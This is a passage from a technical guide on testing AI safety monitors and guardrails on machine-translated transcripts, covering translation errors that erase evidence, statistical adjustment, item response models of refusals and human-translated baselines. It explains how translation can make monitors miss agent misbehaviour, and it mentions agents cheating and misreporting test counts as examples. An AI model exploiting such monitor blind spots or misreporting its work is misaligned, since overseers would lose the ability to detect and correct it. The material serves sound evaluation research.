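| LaBSE | Numerical representations of the two sentences | 78 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
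| COMET-QE | Source and translation, for quality | 28 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

LaBSE always detected a translation of the wrong sentence but was weak at detecting an added "not", probably because two sentences about a refrigerator and ham are about the same things even when they contradict each other. The inference checks did much better because they test whether one sentence follows from the other, but nobody knows how many good translations of these premises they would reject. Some of the added negations were faulty, including some double negatives, so the last column is approximate.

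The inference checks were unreliable in Yoruba. To let 90 of the 100 human translations pass, Wang and Hu had to lower the round-trip threshold to 0.0017, compared with 0.136 in Spanish. One translation model often produced repetitive Yoruba output. This caused 309 collisions, and the round-trip check accepted both copies in every case.

Collision counts don't measure error rates, because two different translations can both be wrong. The premises were also short, artificial and translated without context, and many contained phrases joined by underscores. When Wang and Hu replaced the underscores with spaces, collisions among the edited pairs fell from 63 to 31, although another setting had also changed between the runs. They did not test CometKiwi, xCOMET or a prompted language model as a check. Still, any team can repeat the experiment with its own translation system and the sentences its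 labels depend on.

### A language gap that mostly disappeared

Translation errors can also be numerous enough to distort the conclusion of a whole evaluation. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) re-examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. At first, the models seemed worse at mathematics outside English. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.6% and 82.4%.

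Translation changed the meaning of some questions. The German version of a question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts left out the "not", and another German version turned "5 less" into "5 times less". The scoring script also misread numbers in the French format and often failed on Bengali numerals.

When most of the strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and checked that the models could now solve it. They also reworded 22 of the English questions, mostly because they were ambiguous, and wrote a better script for extracting answers. GPT-5's score in French rose from 80.0% to 90.0% with the new script alone, to 88.0% with the corrected questions alone, and to 98.4% with both. Its English score rose to 99.6%, so the gap between the two languages shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2.

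For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores in the best and worst languages ended up within 2 points of each other. Weaker models still had larger gaps. GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English but 81.2% in Swahili, and GPT-5 Nano scored 97.6% in English but 90.0% in Telugu.

The method favours a small final gap, because the researchers looked for errors where strong models failed and kept revising until the models succeeded. They could have replaced a correct translation with one that was easier for the models. But this objection doesn't apply to the new script, which accounts for much of the change in French. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) also links translation errors to lower accuracy, after controlling for whether models answered the English version correctly.

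The search also missed harmless errors. One German question had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended day, and the researchers noticed the error only when they read the question. A monitor might similarly infer misbehaviour from the rest of a transcript after a translation has garbled the key sentence. The scoring problem can also occur in monitoring if a judge answers "ndiyo" and the script searches for "yes".

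### Questions that no model could answer

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found a case where translation made the expected answer impossible. Twelve models attempted machine-translated mathematics problems in eleven languages. On one pair of problems, all twelve scored 0.0% in Bengali and in Chinese, although three of them solved more than 67% of all the problems.

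The problems ask what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In the English version, each of one owner's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese versions say only "13 puppies". This omission reduces the number of spotted puppies from 801 of 900 to 99, and changes the answer from 89% to 11%. The models that followed the translated text reported 11%.

Beesetty had already compared the numbers in the different translations. This check caught several other errors but missed this one because the 13 was still there. Two more automatic checks, based on sentence lengths and repeated words, were as likely to flag intact translations as damaged ones.

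The discovery came from a disagreement between people and a judge over whether a model had noticed an important detail and then dropped it. Of the wrong Bengali answers that a native speaker reviewed, the judge applied this label to 83.9% and the native speaker to 12.9%. The gap led Beesetty to read the questions. The judge's reference was the English-based answer, so it marked the models as having ignored spots that their version of the question never mentioned. A second Chinese reader, who knew nothing of this, wrote that the model had counted no spots on those puppies because the question mentioned none.

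A translation error can likewise make the label carried over from an English transcript wrong. If several monitors that usually perform well all contradict the label on the same item, the translation is worth reading before blaming the monitors. In mathematics, a translation error often makes the expected answer visibly impossible, but a transcript that has lost its evidence of misbehaviour in translation just looks benign.

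### Auditing label preservation

The most direct check is to have bilingual people label the translations without knowing the source labels. Earlier benchmark projects have tried most of the steps:

1. The team draws random samples of misbehaving and benign transcripts separately, since translation can remove evidence from one group and add it to the other.
2. Bilingual readers apply the rubric to the translations alone. They don't see the source text, its label or the monitor's verdict, and they can answer "unclear".
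3. The same readers label English originals of other transcripts from the samples, to show how often they disagree with the labels when translation plays no part.
4. For each mismatch, another bilingual reader compares the translation with its source and finds the cause. The annotation form in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) suits this step. It asks whether the translation preserves the important meaning and, if not, has the reader mark the shortest faulty passage in each text.
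5. The team corrects the labels that translation changed and reports how many there were in each group.

The English baseline matters because people can disagree with a label for reasons other than translation. In *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which concerns whether one sentence follows from another, four bilingual annotators relabelled 100 English examples and matched the original labels only 71.25% of the time on average. Without that figure, someone could blame translation for every mismatch in the Myanmar-language examples.

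Mismatches between original and new labels should be sorted by cause, because annotator mistakes and wrong original labels can produce them as well as translation errors. For *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak benchmark, a native speaker relabelled 100 translated items and disagreed with the original label on 11. A second annotator attributed six of these to mistakes by the first annotator, three to wrong English labels and two to translation. Two in 100 is an imprecise estimate, compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 7%.

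If sorting every mismatch is too expensive, the team can estimate the share of changed labels from the two agreement rates:

share changed = (A − B)/(2A − 1)

A is the readers' agreement with the labels on the English transcripts, and B is their agreement with the same labels on the translations. The formula assumes two possible labels and readers who are wrong equally often in both languages and on both kinds of transcript. In the running example, translation removed the evidence from 25 of 100 transcripts of misbehaviour. Readers who are right 95% of the time would agree with the English label on 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5% of the translations. The formula gives (0.95 − 0.725)/0.90 = 0.25, the correct share.

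The team can also send readers the transcripts with the worst GEMBA scores, or those where several monitors contradict the label. These transcripts help to find errors but should not count toward the estimated rate, because the team chose them for looking suspicious. If the team corrects labels only where the monitor disagreed with them, it will also overstate the monitor's accuracy, since wrong labels that the monitor matched will stay in the data.

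## Adjusting for translation quality with statistics

Bilingual readers can audit only a sample of translations, but a quality metric can score all of them. The easiest way to test whether translation quality explains a monitor's language gap is to add that score to a statistical model of the monitor's errors and see how much of the gap remains.

### A regression for the monitor's errors

Logistic regression suits verdicts that are either right or wrong. For the English and Swahili transcripts in the running example, the model could be

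P(error) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × Swahili + b₂ × poor translation)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. An error is a verdict that differs from the English label. "Swahili" is 1 for a translated transcript and 0 for an English original. "Poor translation" is 1 if the quality score falls below some threshold and 0 otherwise, and it is 0 for all the originals.

The coefficients are in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an error divided by the probability of a correct verdict.

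- b₀ gives the error rate on the English originals. A rate of 10% corresponds to ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20.
- b₁ compares well-translated Swahili with English, so it is the language gap that remains after adjustment.
- b₂ compares poor translations with good ones.

Suppose half of the Swahili translations are poor and the monitor's error rate rises from 10% in English to 20% in Swahili. Here are two ways that could happen:

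| | English | Swahili, good translation | Swahili, poor translation | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors follow the translation | 10% | 10% | 30% | 0 | 1.35 |
| Errors follow the language | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.81 | 0 |

In the first row, the gap disappears after adjustment, which suggests that translation quality explains it. In the second, the odds of an error are e^0.81 = 2.25 times as high in Swahili at any given quality score. Either the judge reads Swahili badly or the translations have a fault that the score misses. Fitting separate models for misbehaving and benign transcripts helps, because evidence lost in translation causes misses, while clumsy wording causes false alarms.

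### Confounders and mediators

The interpretation of the adjustment depends on why translation quality is related to the monitor's verdicts. Suppose the team wants to know whether the monitor responds to misbehaviour in Swahili, and that long, tangled transcripts are both more likely to contain misbehaviour and harder to translate. The clumsy-text monitor from earlier would then flag misbehaving transcripts more often than benign ones. Tangledness is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together when neither affects the other. Adjusting for translation quality blocks its influence through the translation, as did analysing clumsy and clean transcripts separately.

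If the team instead asks how much worse the monitor performs in Swahili than in English, quality is a mediator, a step through which a cause has its effect. Translation into Swahili removes some evidence, so the monitor misses the misbehaviour. Quality can't confound this comparison when every transcript appears in both languages, because nothing about a transcript determines its language. Adjusting for quality removes the part of the gap that translation caused. The unadjusted gap measures how much worse the monitor performs on machine-translated text, and the adjusted gap estimates how much worse it would perform if the translations were good.

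That estimate can still be wrong. Convoluted transcripts may be harder to judge even in English, in which case b₂ partly reflects errors that the monitor would have made without translation. Adding the monitor's verdict on the English original to the statistical model reduces this problem.

The team can't tell from the data alone whether translation quality is a confounder or a mediator. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that reversing the arrow between a covariate and the supposed cause turns a confounder into a mediator but leaves every correlation unchanged. The team has to decide from what it knows about how the transcripts were produced.

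Adjusting for a mediator can also make a gap larger. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated a population in which education reduced smoking, and so breast cancer, but raised the risk of breast cancer in other ways. Overall, education increased the risk by 2 percentage points, but after adjustment for smoking the increase appeared to be 13. Opposing effects could also cancel out in a monitor. If clumsy translations add 10 flags per 100 transcripts and the judge's leniency in Swahili removes 10, the flag rate is the same as in English. Adjusting for clumsiness would then reveal a gap of 10 flags per 100 transcripts, which is useful for diagnosing the judge but would be wrong to report as the difference in flag rates.

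Odds ratios can also change after adjustment for a variable that is neither a confounder nor a mediator, as Smit and colleagues mention. Suppose half the transcripts in each language are easy and half are hard. The error rate rises from 10% in English to 50% in Swahili on the easy transcripts, and from 50% to 90% on the hard ones. The odds ratio is 9 in both groups. When the groups are combined, the rate rises from 30% to 70% and the odds ratio is 5.4, even though difficulty is unrelated to language. The difference is 40 percentage points in each group and overall, so it is safer to convert the coefficients to percentage points before comparing models with and without the quality score.

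### Why a noisy score adjusts too little

Even when adjustment is appropriate, it works only as well as the score measures quality. Zoh and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a confounder accounts for the whole relation between two variables. Applied to a monitor, let

- γ be the correlation between misbehaviour and true translation faults,
- β be the correlation between the monitor's score and true translation faults,
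- α be the correlation between the quality metric and true translation faults.

The monitor reacts only to faults, so its score correlates γβ with misbehaviour. If the team could adjust for the true faults, that correlation would fall to zero. Adjusting for the metric removes only a share α² of the covariance behind it, and the formula in Zoh and colleagues simplifies to

remaining correlation = γβ(1 − α²)/√((1 − α²γ²)(1 − α²β²))

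The metrics may be noisy enough for this to matter a lot. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* compared four automatic metrics with native speakers' ratings of 315 translations in each of three languages. The average correlation was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. The highest was 0.36, for xCOMET in Bengali. If we treat the ratings as true translation quality and take γ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the score of a monitor that cannot detect misbehaviour would still correlate 0.40 with misbehaviour before adjusting for xCOMET and 0.37 after, so the monitor would appear to pass the test. The native speakers' ratings also contain errors, so the metrics may be somewhat better than these correlations suggest.

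When quality is a mediator, the same noise leaves part of the translation effect in b₁, and the team blames the judge for it.

Collecting more transcripts makes the false conclusion more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false-positive rates approached 100% in some cases with large samples, because a large sample makes even a small leftover correlation statistically significant. They also found that false-positive rates were highest when measures were moderately reliable. According to Zoh and colleagues, this came from assuming that the covariate and the supposed cause were equally unreliable. If only the covariate is noisy, measuring it more reliably always reduces the spurious correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly.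 For a monitor, this requires an estimate of how noisy the quality score is, for example from a sample that people have rated more than once.

### Translation errors in benchmark scores

Thellmann and colleagues used individual translation errors instead of an overall quality score. Their regression covers 651 machine-translated questions on science, general knowledge and mathematics in official EU languages. Four language models marked the errors in each translation, and one of them, GPT-5.2, also marked problems in the English originals. Eight other models then answered the questions in both languages. The regression was

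P(correct) = σ(β_T T + β_S S + β_EN y_EN + C)

Here T is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error, S is 1 if the English original has a problem, and y_EN is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. C stands for fixed effects, which are separate baselines for each language, benchmark and model. They keep the general difficulty of a language or weakness of a model from being mistaken for an effect of translation errors.

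A marked translation error was associated with a drop of 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, depending on which model marked the errors. Among questions that the tested model had answered correctly in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of the translations, so the estimate based on its marks, 6.8 points per faulty translation, implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points. Leaving S out hardly changed the results.

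If a monitor's accuracy fell by 10 points between English and Swahili and the same figures applied, translation errors would account for 4.3 points and other causes for 5.7. Nobody has shown that the figures apply to monitors, and the estimates are uncertain. On 225 items annotated by professional translators, GPT-5.2's marks matched the translators' only moderately well (0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. If the models' marking mistakes were random, the true loss from translation errors is probably larger than the estimate. If the models tended to mark errors in difficult questions, it could be smaller. The English control is also noisy, since one right answer doesn't prove that a question is easy for a model. Thellmann and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational.

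They also predicted how the eight models would have scored without translation errors. Scores rose by 1 to 4.6 points, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. This is weaker evidence than it appears. The regression gives every model the same log-odds penalty for errors, so the ranking could hardly have changed. A team comparing several monitors would need to add a term that lets errors hurt some monitors more than others before concluding that translation errors don't change their ranking.

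### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

A regression on errors needs labels that are right in both languages. Measurement invariance, the requirement that equal misbehaviour gets an equal score in every language, is a more general standard. In terms of expected scores (E), it is

E(score | misbehaviour = m, language = L) = E(score | misbehaviour = m)

for every amount m and language L. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) sets the same standard for multilingual judges, whose scores should depend on the quality of a text and not on its language. Existing judges don't seem to meet it. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges gave the same content higher scores in Hindi and Hebrew than in Italian, French or Spanish.

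Invariance can also fail for some test items and hold for others. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. With a translated test, the groups are the people who take each language version. If every item is somewhat harder in Swahili, that is a general language effect. If one item's difficulty rises much more than that of the others, the item has DIF, and a mistranslation may be the cause.

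Researchers usually look for DIF with item response theory, a family of models that predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In a test of monitors, the monitors would be the test-takers, the transcripts would be the items, and a correct verdict would count as a correct answer.

### An item response model of refusals

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* applies this method to models' refusals of harmful requests. The researchers used 315 requests in ten languages and 61 configurations of 16 models, which differed in settings such as how random the output was. Each configuration answered every request ten times, which gave 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded them, and the researchers reduced its grades to safe or unsafe. The model is

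P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

for request i, configuration j and language L. Four parameters do most of the work:

- θ_j is the configuration's general tendency to respond safely.
- β_i is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ_L is the extra difficulty of the language across all requests.
- τ_iL is the extra difficulty of this request in this language, which is the DIF.

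The prediction also depends on δ_jL, which lets a configuration's safety vary by language, and α_i, the discrimination, which is how sharply a request separates safer configurations from less safe ones. English is the reference language, so γ, τ and δ are zero for English.

For example, if θ = 2, β = 0.5 and α = 1, the probability of a safe response in English is σ(1.5) = 82%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it is σ(1.0) = 73%. If the request also has τ = 2 in that language, the probability falls to σ(−1.0) = 27%.

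The responses alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from τ for every Swahili request would leave all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchors, requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages, and held their τ close to zero. They also used a prior that pulls most of the other τ values toward zero unless the data clearly support a gap.

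The method's weak point is its anchors, which can have DIF themselves. In simulations where half the requests had DIF, all in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors had it, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mix of directions like the one estimated from the real data, the figure was 27%. Translation could well cause one-sided DIF, for instance by making many requests sound less harmful. If it affected every request equally, the model would assign the whole effect to γ and none of it to τ.

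Translation quality was only weakly related to τ. The correlation was about −0.10 for the automatic metrics, which therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in τ, and −0.01 for native speakers' ratings. However, translations that native speakers rated poor or unintelligible had a mean τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for those rated good or excellent. This difference had little effect on the overall correlation because only 40 of the 945 rated translations were in the poor or unintelligible group.

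The largest gaps included six severe mistranslations that had lost or changed the harmful meaning, compared with about two expected by chance. One request about car theft accounted for seven of the 15 largest gaps. A native speaker confirmed that its Bengali version had lost the criminal meaning, and the judge rated only 43% of the responses to that version as safe.

However, bad translation does not explain all the large gaps. Native speakers also examined 30 cases with a perfect translation and a very high τ. In 12 of them, they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an institution unfamiliar to speakers of the target language. The other 18 remain unexplained.

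τ is what remains after the model has accounted for everything else, so a high value doesn't identify a cause. The equation has no term for the judge. If GPT-5.2 misread one request in Swahili, the mistake would raise or lower τ, and if it were lenient throughout Swahili, the leniency would go into γ. The researchers checked part of this by having two other models grade 9,450 of the responses. Disagreement among the three judges correlated about 0.10 with the size of τ, as weakly as translation quality did. But the judges may share a misreading.

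The gaps are fairly stable. Estimates of τ from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90. Including τ also raised the model's AUROC for predicting held-out responses from 0.89 to 0.94. This makes τ a good guide to which translations a bilingual reader should check first.

### Do item parameters carry across languages?

The model of refusals gives each request one discrimination value, α_i, for all ten languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested this kind of assumption on two translated benchmarks: MGSM, the school mathematics problems that Peter and colleagues corrected, and Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. About 100 models answered each benchmark, and the researchers estimated the item parameters separately in each language.

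Item difficulty carried over best between languages. On MGSM, the agreement between languages on which items were hardest was between 0.52 and 0.54, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement on discrimination was only about 0.18. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore not do so in Swahili. If the same holds for harmful requests, forcing α_i to be equal across languages could create some of the gaps that appear as τ.

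Dhar and colleagues then tested items for DIF in difficulty, using the items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors. On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested Global MMLU items were significantly easier or harder than in English, after adjusting for the language's overall difficulty. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%.

The researchers did not inspect the items for translation errors, so it is unclear how much of the DIF came from bad translation. Some of it probably did, since they used the original, uncorrected MGSM. The models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better with awkward wording. Still, a team that treats all its translated transcripts as equally difficult in both languages is making an assumption that failed for a third to a half of the items on these benchmarks.

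### "Quality scores barely differ, so translation cannot be the cause"

Translation can cause a monitor's extra misses even when the average quality score is about the same in every language, or when quality hardly correlates with the monitor's errors. Suppose 1,000 English transcripts contain misbehaviour and the monitor misses 100 of them. Translation into Swahili removes the evidence from 40. The monitor flags only 10% of benign transcripts, so it misses 36 of those 40. It misses 96 of the other 960, the same rate as in English. Misses rise from 100 to 132, and translation caused all 32 of the extra ones.

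If the 40 damaged translations each score 0.10 lower on a quality metric, the average falls by only 0.004. Losing the evidence correlates 0.46 with being missed. If the metric correlates 0.3 with lost evidence and is otherwise unrelated to misses, its correlation with misses will be about 0.46 × 0.3 = 0.14. It then accounts for 2% of the variation in misses, even though translation causes the entire language gap.

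The averages may not be comparable between languages either. If nearly all the translations get the same score, a regression has almost no variation from which to estimate the effect of quality.

If the gap disappears after adjusting for translation quality, poor translation didn't necessarily cause it. Judges also tend to be worse at reading languages with poor translations, so the quality score can partly reflect the judge's difficulty with the language. Comparing good and poor translations within Swahili avoids some of this problem, but the translation system and the judge may still both make mistakes on a hard passage.

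To rule out lost evidence as the cause of a drop in sensitivity, a team needs to measure how often translation loses evidence. If bilingual readers check 300 randomly chosen translations of misbehaving transcripts and find that all of them still deserve their labels, the true rate of changed labels is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). Lost evidence could then lower the monitor's sensitivity by at most about 0.01 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. A larger drop would need another explanation, such as clumsy wording.

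## Human-translated subsets

A team can measure how much machine translation worsens the monitor's performance by having people translate some of the same transcripts and running the monitor on both versions. If the monitor does better on the human translations, something about the machine translations was causing some of its errors.

### Building the subset

The comparison needs an English original, a human translation and a machine translation of every transcript in the subset.

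1. The team draws a stratified sample: it divides the transcripts into groups, such as misbehaving and benign, and samples at random within each.
2. Professional translators translate whole transcripts without seeing the labels, the monitor's verdicts or the machine translations.
3. The team forbids translators to edit machine output, or at least has them record where they did.
4. A second bilingual reader checks whether each translation, human or machine, still deserves its English label.
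5. The team runs the same monitor on all three versions, with the same prompt and threshold.

Choosing only transcripts that the monitor got wrong in machine translation would make the human translations look better than they are. Some of those errors were due to chance, so the monitor would make fewer errors on any new version of these transcripts, even another machine translation.

Translators who know that a transcript contains cheating may make the cheating more explicit, which would help the monitor for reasons unrelated to translation quality. Translators should preserve the model's mistakes, because an error in a transcript can be evidence. Thellmann and colleagues note that translation corrects some errors in the English source and preserves or worsens others. If an agent reports 41 passing tests in one place and 14 in another, a translator who makes the numbers match removes the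 contradiction.

One translator should handle a whole transcript, so that names and terms stay the same in the reasoning, the actions and the final answer. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) traces grammatical mismatches in existing benchmarks to translating questions and answers separately.

Human-edited machine translations weaken the comparison with machine output because they keep much of the machine's wording. Yukhymenko and colleagues report that people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated texts in Global MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark from the previous section. Suppose a monitor is 7 points more accurate on human translations than on raw machine output. If people had translated only a random fifth of the "human" subset and the rest were raw machine output, the team would measure a difference of about 1.4 points.

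The second reader has to know the rubric as well as the language. *SGHateCheck* (2024), a set of hate-speech tests in four languages of Singapore, is a model for this. The researchers explained their definition of hate speech to the annotators and screened them with a sample labelling task in the relevant language.

### Splitting the gap

The monitor's loss of accuracy between English and machine-translated Swahili is the sum of two differences:

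English − machine = (English − human) + (human − machine)

If the monitor's accuracy is 0.90 on the English transcripts, 0.87 on the human translations and 0.80 on the machine translations, then

0.10 = 0.03 + 0.07

The team would gain the 7 points by replacing its machine translation with these translators' work. The gain doesn't show whether the machine translation lost evidence or only sounded clumsy. Separate figures for misbehaving and benign transcripts hint at which happened, as does an experiment that damages translations on purpose. If the machine translation lost evidence, some of the 7 points reflect that loss rather than mistakes by the monitor.

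The remaining 3 points include the effect of any evidence the human translators lost, as well as any effect of the monitor's weaker Swahili. When a translation removes the evidence, the monitor's chance of matching the English label falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If the translators lost the evidence in 7 or 8 of 100 misbehaving transcripts, the monitor would match about 7.5 × 0.8 = 6 fewer labels out of 200. That would account for all 3 points, even if the monitor read Swahili as well as English.

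The human − machine difference also depends on the judge as well as the translation system. A judge with excellent Swahili might understand a clumsy machine translation and lose only 2 points where a weaker judge loses 7. Neither difference measures whether models misbehave more in Swahili, because all three versions come from the same English transcript.

### Paired tests and sample size

With 200 transcripts, accuracies of 0.87 and 0.80 mean 174 and 160 correct verdicts. Because the monitor judges both versions of each transcript, the team can count the transcripts it judged correctly in only one version.

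| | Right on machine version | Wrong on machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on human version | 152 | 22 |
| Wrong on human version | 8 | 18 |

McNemar's test uses only the 22 + 8 = 30 discordant pairs, where the monitor was right on one version and wrong on the other. If the choice of translation made no difference, these should split about evenly. The statistic is

(22 − 8)²/(22 + 8) = 6.5

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. In other words, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100 such experiments if the monitor did equally well on both kinds of translation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 12 points. Had the team used different transcripts for the human and machine versions, the same accuracies would have given a p-value of about 0.06, because some of the difference could have come from one set being harder.

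A subset of 50 transcripts with the same proportions would have on average 5.5 discordant pairs in one direction and 2 in the other. The statistic would drop to about 1.6 and the p-value would rise to 0.2. The interval would run from 4 points in favour of the machine translations to 18 points in favour of the human ones, so the result would be inconclusive.

The 3-point difference between English and human translation is even harder to measure. Suppose the monitor is right only in English on 16 transcripts and right only in the human translation on 10. McNemar's statistic is 36/26 = 1.4, and the interval for the difference runs from −2 to 8 points. The team would need about 1,130 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 240 for a 7-point difference. Few teams can pay for a thousand human translations per language, so most will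 be able to measure the accuracy lost to machine translation but not the remaining difference between English and human translation. They should report the interval, since a small difference that isn't significant is no evidence that the judge works well in Swahili.

These numbers are totals for all transcripts. To estimate sensitivity and specificity separately, the team needs that many misbehaving transcripts and the same number of benign ones.

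Many monitors also give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next, which adds discordant pairs unrelated to translation. These pairs should split evenly, so they don't bias the difference, but they make it harder to detect. Averaging several runs on each version reduces this noise but can't make up for having too few transcripts.

### Human and machine translations in existing benchmarks

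Three recent studies tested models on the same questions in human and machine translation, and their results differ on which version is easier. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) found in *MultiLoKo* that machine translation lowers scores on average. Human translators and Google Translate each translated the study's short factual questions from English into 30 languages. Eleven models then answered 250 questions per language, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

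Every model scored lower on average on the machine translations than on the human ones, by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. Results for individual models and languages ranged from 10 points in favour of machine translation to 22 points in favour of human translation. In Russian, Swedish and Urdu, the models did better on the machine translations on average. The ranking of the models was almost the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that machine translation made some questions unanswerable.

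*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) found no loss of accuracy from machine translation. It used 25 multiple-choice questions, 11 on mathematics and 14 on reading, from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, in 43 languages. PISA's own translations go through an unusually thorough process, in which specialists assess in advance how translatable each item is and later reconcile differences between versions. Google Translate produced the machine versions. Claude models answered 92.3% of the human-translated questions correctly and 92.8% of the machine-translated ones. GPT-5.1 scored 89.5% and 90.1% respectively.

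The study collected 107,500 answers to only 25 questions, so it provides much less evidence about translation than the number of answers would imply. Sixteen of the questions were also too easy to reveal much, with scores from 94% to nearly 100% in both versions. On the nine hardest questions, Claude scored 80.0% and 80.5% in the two versions, and GPT-5.1 scored 75.6% and 76.7%.

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a larger difference in favour of machine translation. They tested 25 decision models, language models trained to return a probability for each possible answer so that other software can act on it. Some guardrails, which block harmful requests, work this way. In most of the study, the translation method differed between tasks and languages, so the researchers added a paired control in which GPT-6 Astra translated English questions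 from two benchmarks that already had human translations: Belebele, which tests reading comprehension, and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The models scored higher on GPT-6 Astra's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. The average rose from 94.1% with human translation to 97.7% on Belebele, and from 81.2% to 87.1% on XNLI. For Tamil reading questions, it rose from 83.5% to 92.6%.

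Each benchmark had only 100 questions per language, so the intervals can be wide. On XNLI in Swahili, the models scored 4.4 points higher on the model translation, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.4. Averaging over 25 models didn't make that interval narrow, because they all answered the same 100 questions.

The table puts the three studies on the same scale. A positive number means that models did better on the human translation.

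| Questions | Machine translation by | Human − machine, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, average of 11 models | Google Translate | +3.5 |
| PISA questions, Claude | Google Translate | −0.5 |
| PISA questions, GPT-5.1 | Google Translate | −0.6 |
| Belebele, average of 25 models | GPT-6 Astra | −3.6 |
| XNLI, average of 25 models | GPT-6 Astra | −5.9 |

The translation system can't be the only reason for the disagreement, since the factual questions and the PISA questions both went through Google Translate. The type of question probably matters too. A model can often choose the right option in a slightly garbled multiple-choice question, but a factual question may become impossible to answer if one name is mistranslated. Monitoring resembles both tasks, because a monitor usually chooses between two verdicts but its choice may depend on a single sentence. None of these benchmarks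 is a good guide to the size or even the direction of the difference for a monitor.

### Human translation as a baseline

The split into English − human and human − machine invites the assumption that human translation is neutral, so that any further loss is the machine's fault. Du and colleagues' XNLI results show what happens when that assumption fails. The models scored 91.2% in English, so the split is

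91.2 − 87.1 = (91.2 − 81.2) + (81.2 − 87.1)

4.1 = 10.0 − 5.9

Machine translation appears to have raised the models' scores relative to human translation. If the human translations are a fair baseline, the models lose 10 points outside English, and the machine-translated test understates that loss by more than half. If the human translations are faulty, the true loss could be 4 points or less.

Du and colleagues lean toward the view that the machine-translated version is too easy. They suggest that a language model's translation stays close to the English source, which makes it easier for other models than text written or translated by a person. They conclude that test sets translated by language models understate the gap between languages.

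There is also good evidence that some of the human translations in XNLI are faulty. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, asked native speakers to label 200 items in each of three languages and compared their labels with the original English ones. The labels matched for 90.5% of the English items, but for only 66.5% of the professionally translated Hindi items and 60% of the Urdu ones. When the items were translated by Google Translate instead, the labels matched for 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu.

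One item describes a day as "pretty scary" in English, which contradicts the claim that it was relaxing. The human translator took "pretty" to mean beautiful, so the Urdu describes a beautiful day. The Urdu description no longer contradicts the claim, but the item is still labelled "contradiction".

The problem varies by language. XNLI reports a similar check in which people recovered the original labels for 85% of the English items and 83% of the French ones, and it concludes that translation lost no information. However, validating human translators in French would reveal little about translation into Urdu.

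Agrawal and colleagues also found some support for the idea that machine translation stays closer to English. They compared the words an older language model weighted heavily in the English text with those it weighted heavily in the translation. The overlap was greater for machine translations than for human ones (42% compared with 40% in Swahili), which they attribute to machine translation being more literal.

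A model may do better on a machine translation because the human version is wrong or because the machine version is unnaturally easy, and both can happen in the same benchmark. Translation can also make a question easier by accident. Yukhymenko and colleagues point out that in languages with gendered adjectives, the endings of the translated answer options can reveal the correct one.

The second reader in step 4 can help separate these explanations. Suppose a monitor is more accurate on machine translations than on human ones. If the reader finds that the human translations changed more labels, the team should correct those labels and compare the accuracies again. If both versions preserve labels equally well and the monitor still does better on the machine versions, the machine text is probably easier for it, and its accuracy on the human text better predicts its accuracy on text that was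 not translated from English. Du and colleagues did not have a native speaker review GPT-6 Astra's translations, nor did they check whether the labels on the XNLI items were still correct.

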